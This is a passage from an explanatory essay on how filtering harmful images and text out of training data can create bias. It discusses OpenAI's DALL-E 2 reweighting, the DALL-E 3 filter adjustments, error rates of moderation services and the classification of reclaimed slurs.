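OpenAI found a similar loss while building an image generator, and corrected much of it. Its 2022 post *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes filtering sexual and violent pictures out of hundreds of millions of captioned images. OpenAI set the filters to miss as few of these pictures as possible, because teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of those removed broke no rule.

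OpenAI tested the effect of filtering by training two copies of an earlier image model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. Filtering had also made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions, and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggested that this happened because the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often, because the classifiers were biased, or both.

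If the two words had been equally common before, losses of 14% and 6% would lower the share for "woman" only from 50% to 47.8%. This change is too small to explain the pictures of chief executives by itself. The losses may have been much more uneven for some kinds of picture than for the captions as a whole, or the model may have exaggerated the imbalance.

To correct this, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. Its example starts with equal numbers of cat and dog photos. If a filter removes half of the cat photos and three quarters of the dog photos, two thirds of the remaining photos show cats. Counting every remaining dog photo twice restores the balance.

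To avoid choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set. Each image then got the weight

$$w=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{filtered}\mid\text{image})}$$

If the classifier gave an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, that image counted four times. OpenAI kept this classifier simple on purpose, because a very good one might have learned the filter's exact rule. The simple one picked up the broad categories that the filter had thinned out.

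After reweighting, the frequency of one of the two words was about 1% below its original level and the other's was about 1% above. The post is unclear about which was which, but The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* takes "woman" to be the one that fell. The filtered model's pictures also became much more like the unfiltered model's. Reweighting corrected only the bias the filters had added, so a model that already drew too many male chief executives would still do so. OpenAI later addressed the remaining bias with a guardrail for prompts that don't specify race or gender. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users were then 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

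In the invented example, counting each remaining document about group B 1.22 times would restore the group's 10% share. But it would also give more weight to the 1,000 hateful documents the filter missed, and it couldn't bring back the 19,000 harmless ones the filter removed. If most of those were in a dialect, the dialect would still be scarce.

### How far better classifiers help

A better classifier avoids that problem by keeping the harmless text. If the false alarm rate for group B fell from 20% to 2%, the group's share would return to 10% without reweighting.

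OpenAI took this route with its next image generator. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material. It reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against drawing women, but gives no figures for either. It does give figures for the filter that checks finished pictures for sexual content. Adjusting that filter's training settings cut false alarms on one test from 22.3% to 16.9%, and better labels and training examples then cut them to 10.4%. The share of sexual images caught barely changed, from 88.9% to 88.1%. On pictures from early users, the same steps raised the share caught from 73.5% to 92.5%.

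The moderation services that Hartmann and colleagues tested also differed widely. On a set of long online comments, Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.5% of the harmless comments and missed 8.1% of the hateful ones, while Microsoft's wrongly flagged 20.4% and missed 28.1%. A customer could have reduced both kinds of error on these comments by switching from Microsoft's service to Amazon's. But Amazon's did not lead on every dataset. On a set of short posts, it wrongly flagged 44.2% of the harmless ones.

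Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, remain hard to classify even for newer systems. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models on 300 posts labelled by members of the affected communities. No system reliably agreed with the communities' labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black speakers. Chance and Chang also gave definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the systems that accept written instructions. The definitions changed how the models explained their decisions more than the decisions themselves.

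The communities labeled the text on the assumption that the writer belonged to the group in question. A data filter usually has no information about whether the writer of an anonymous web page belongs to that group, and better training can't supply it when the text contains no clue.
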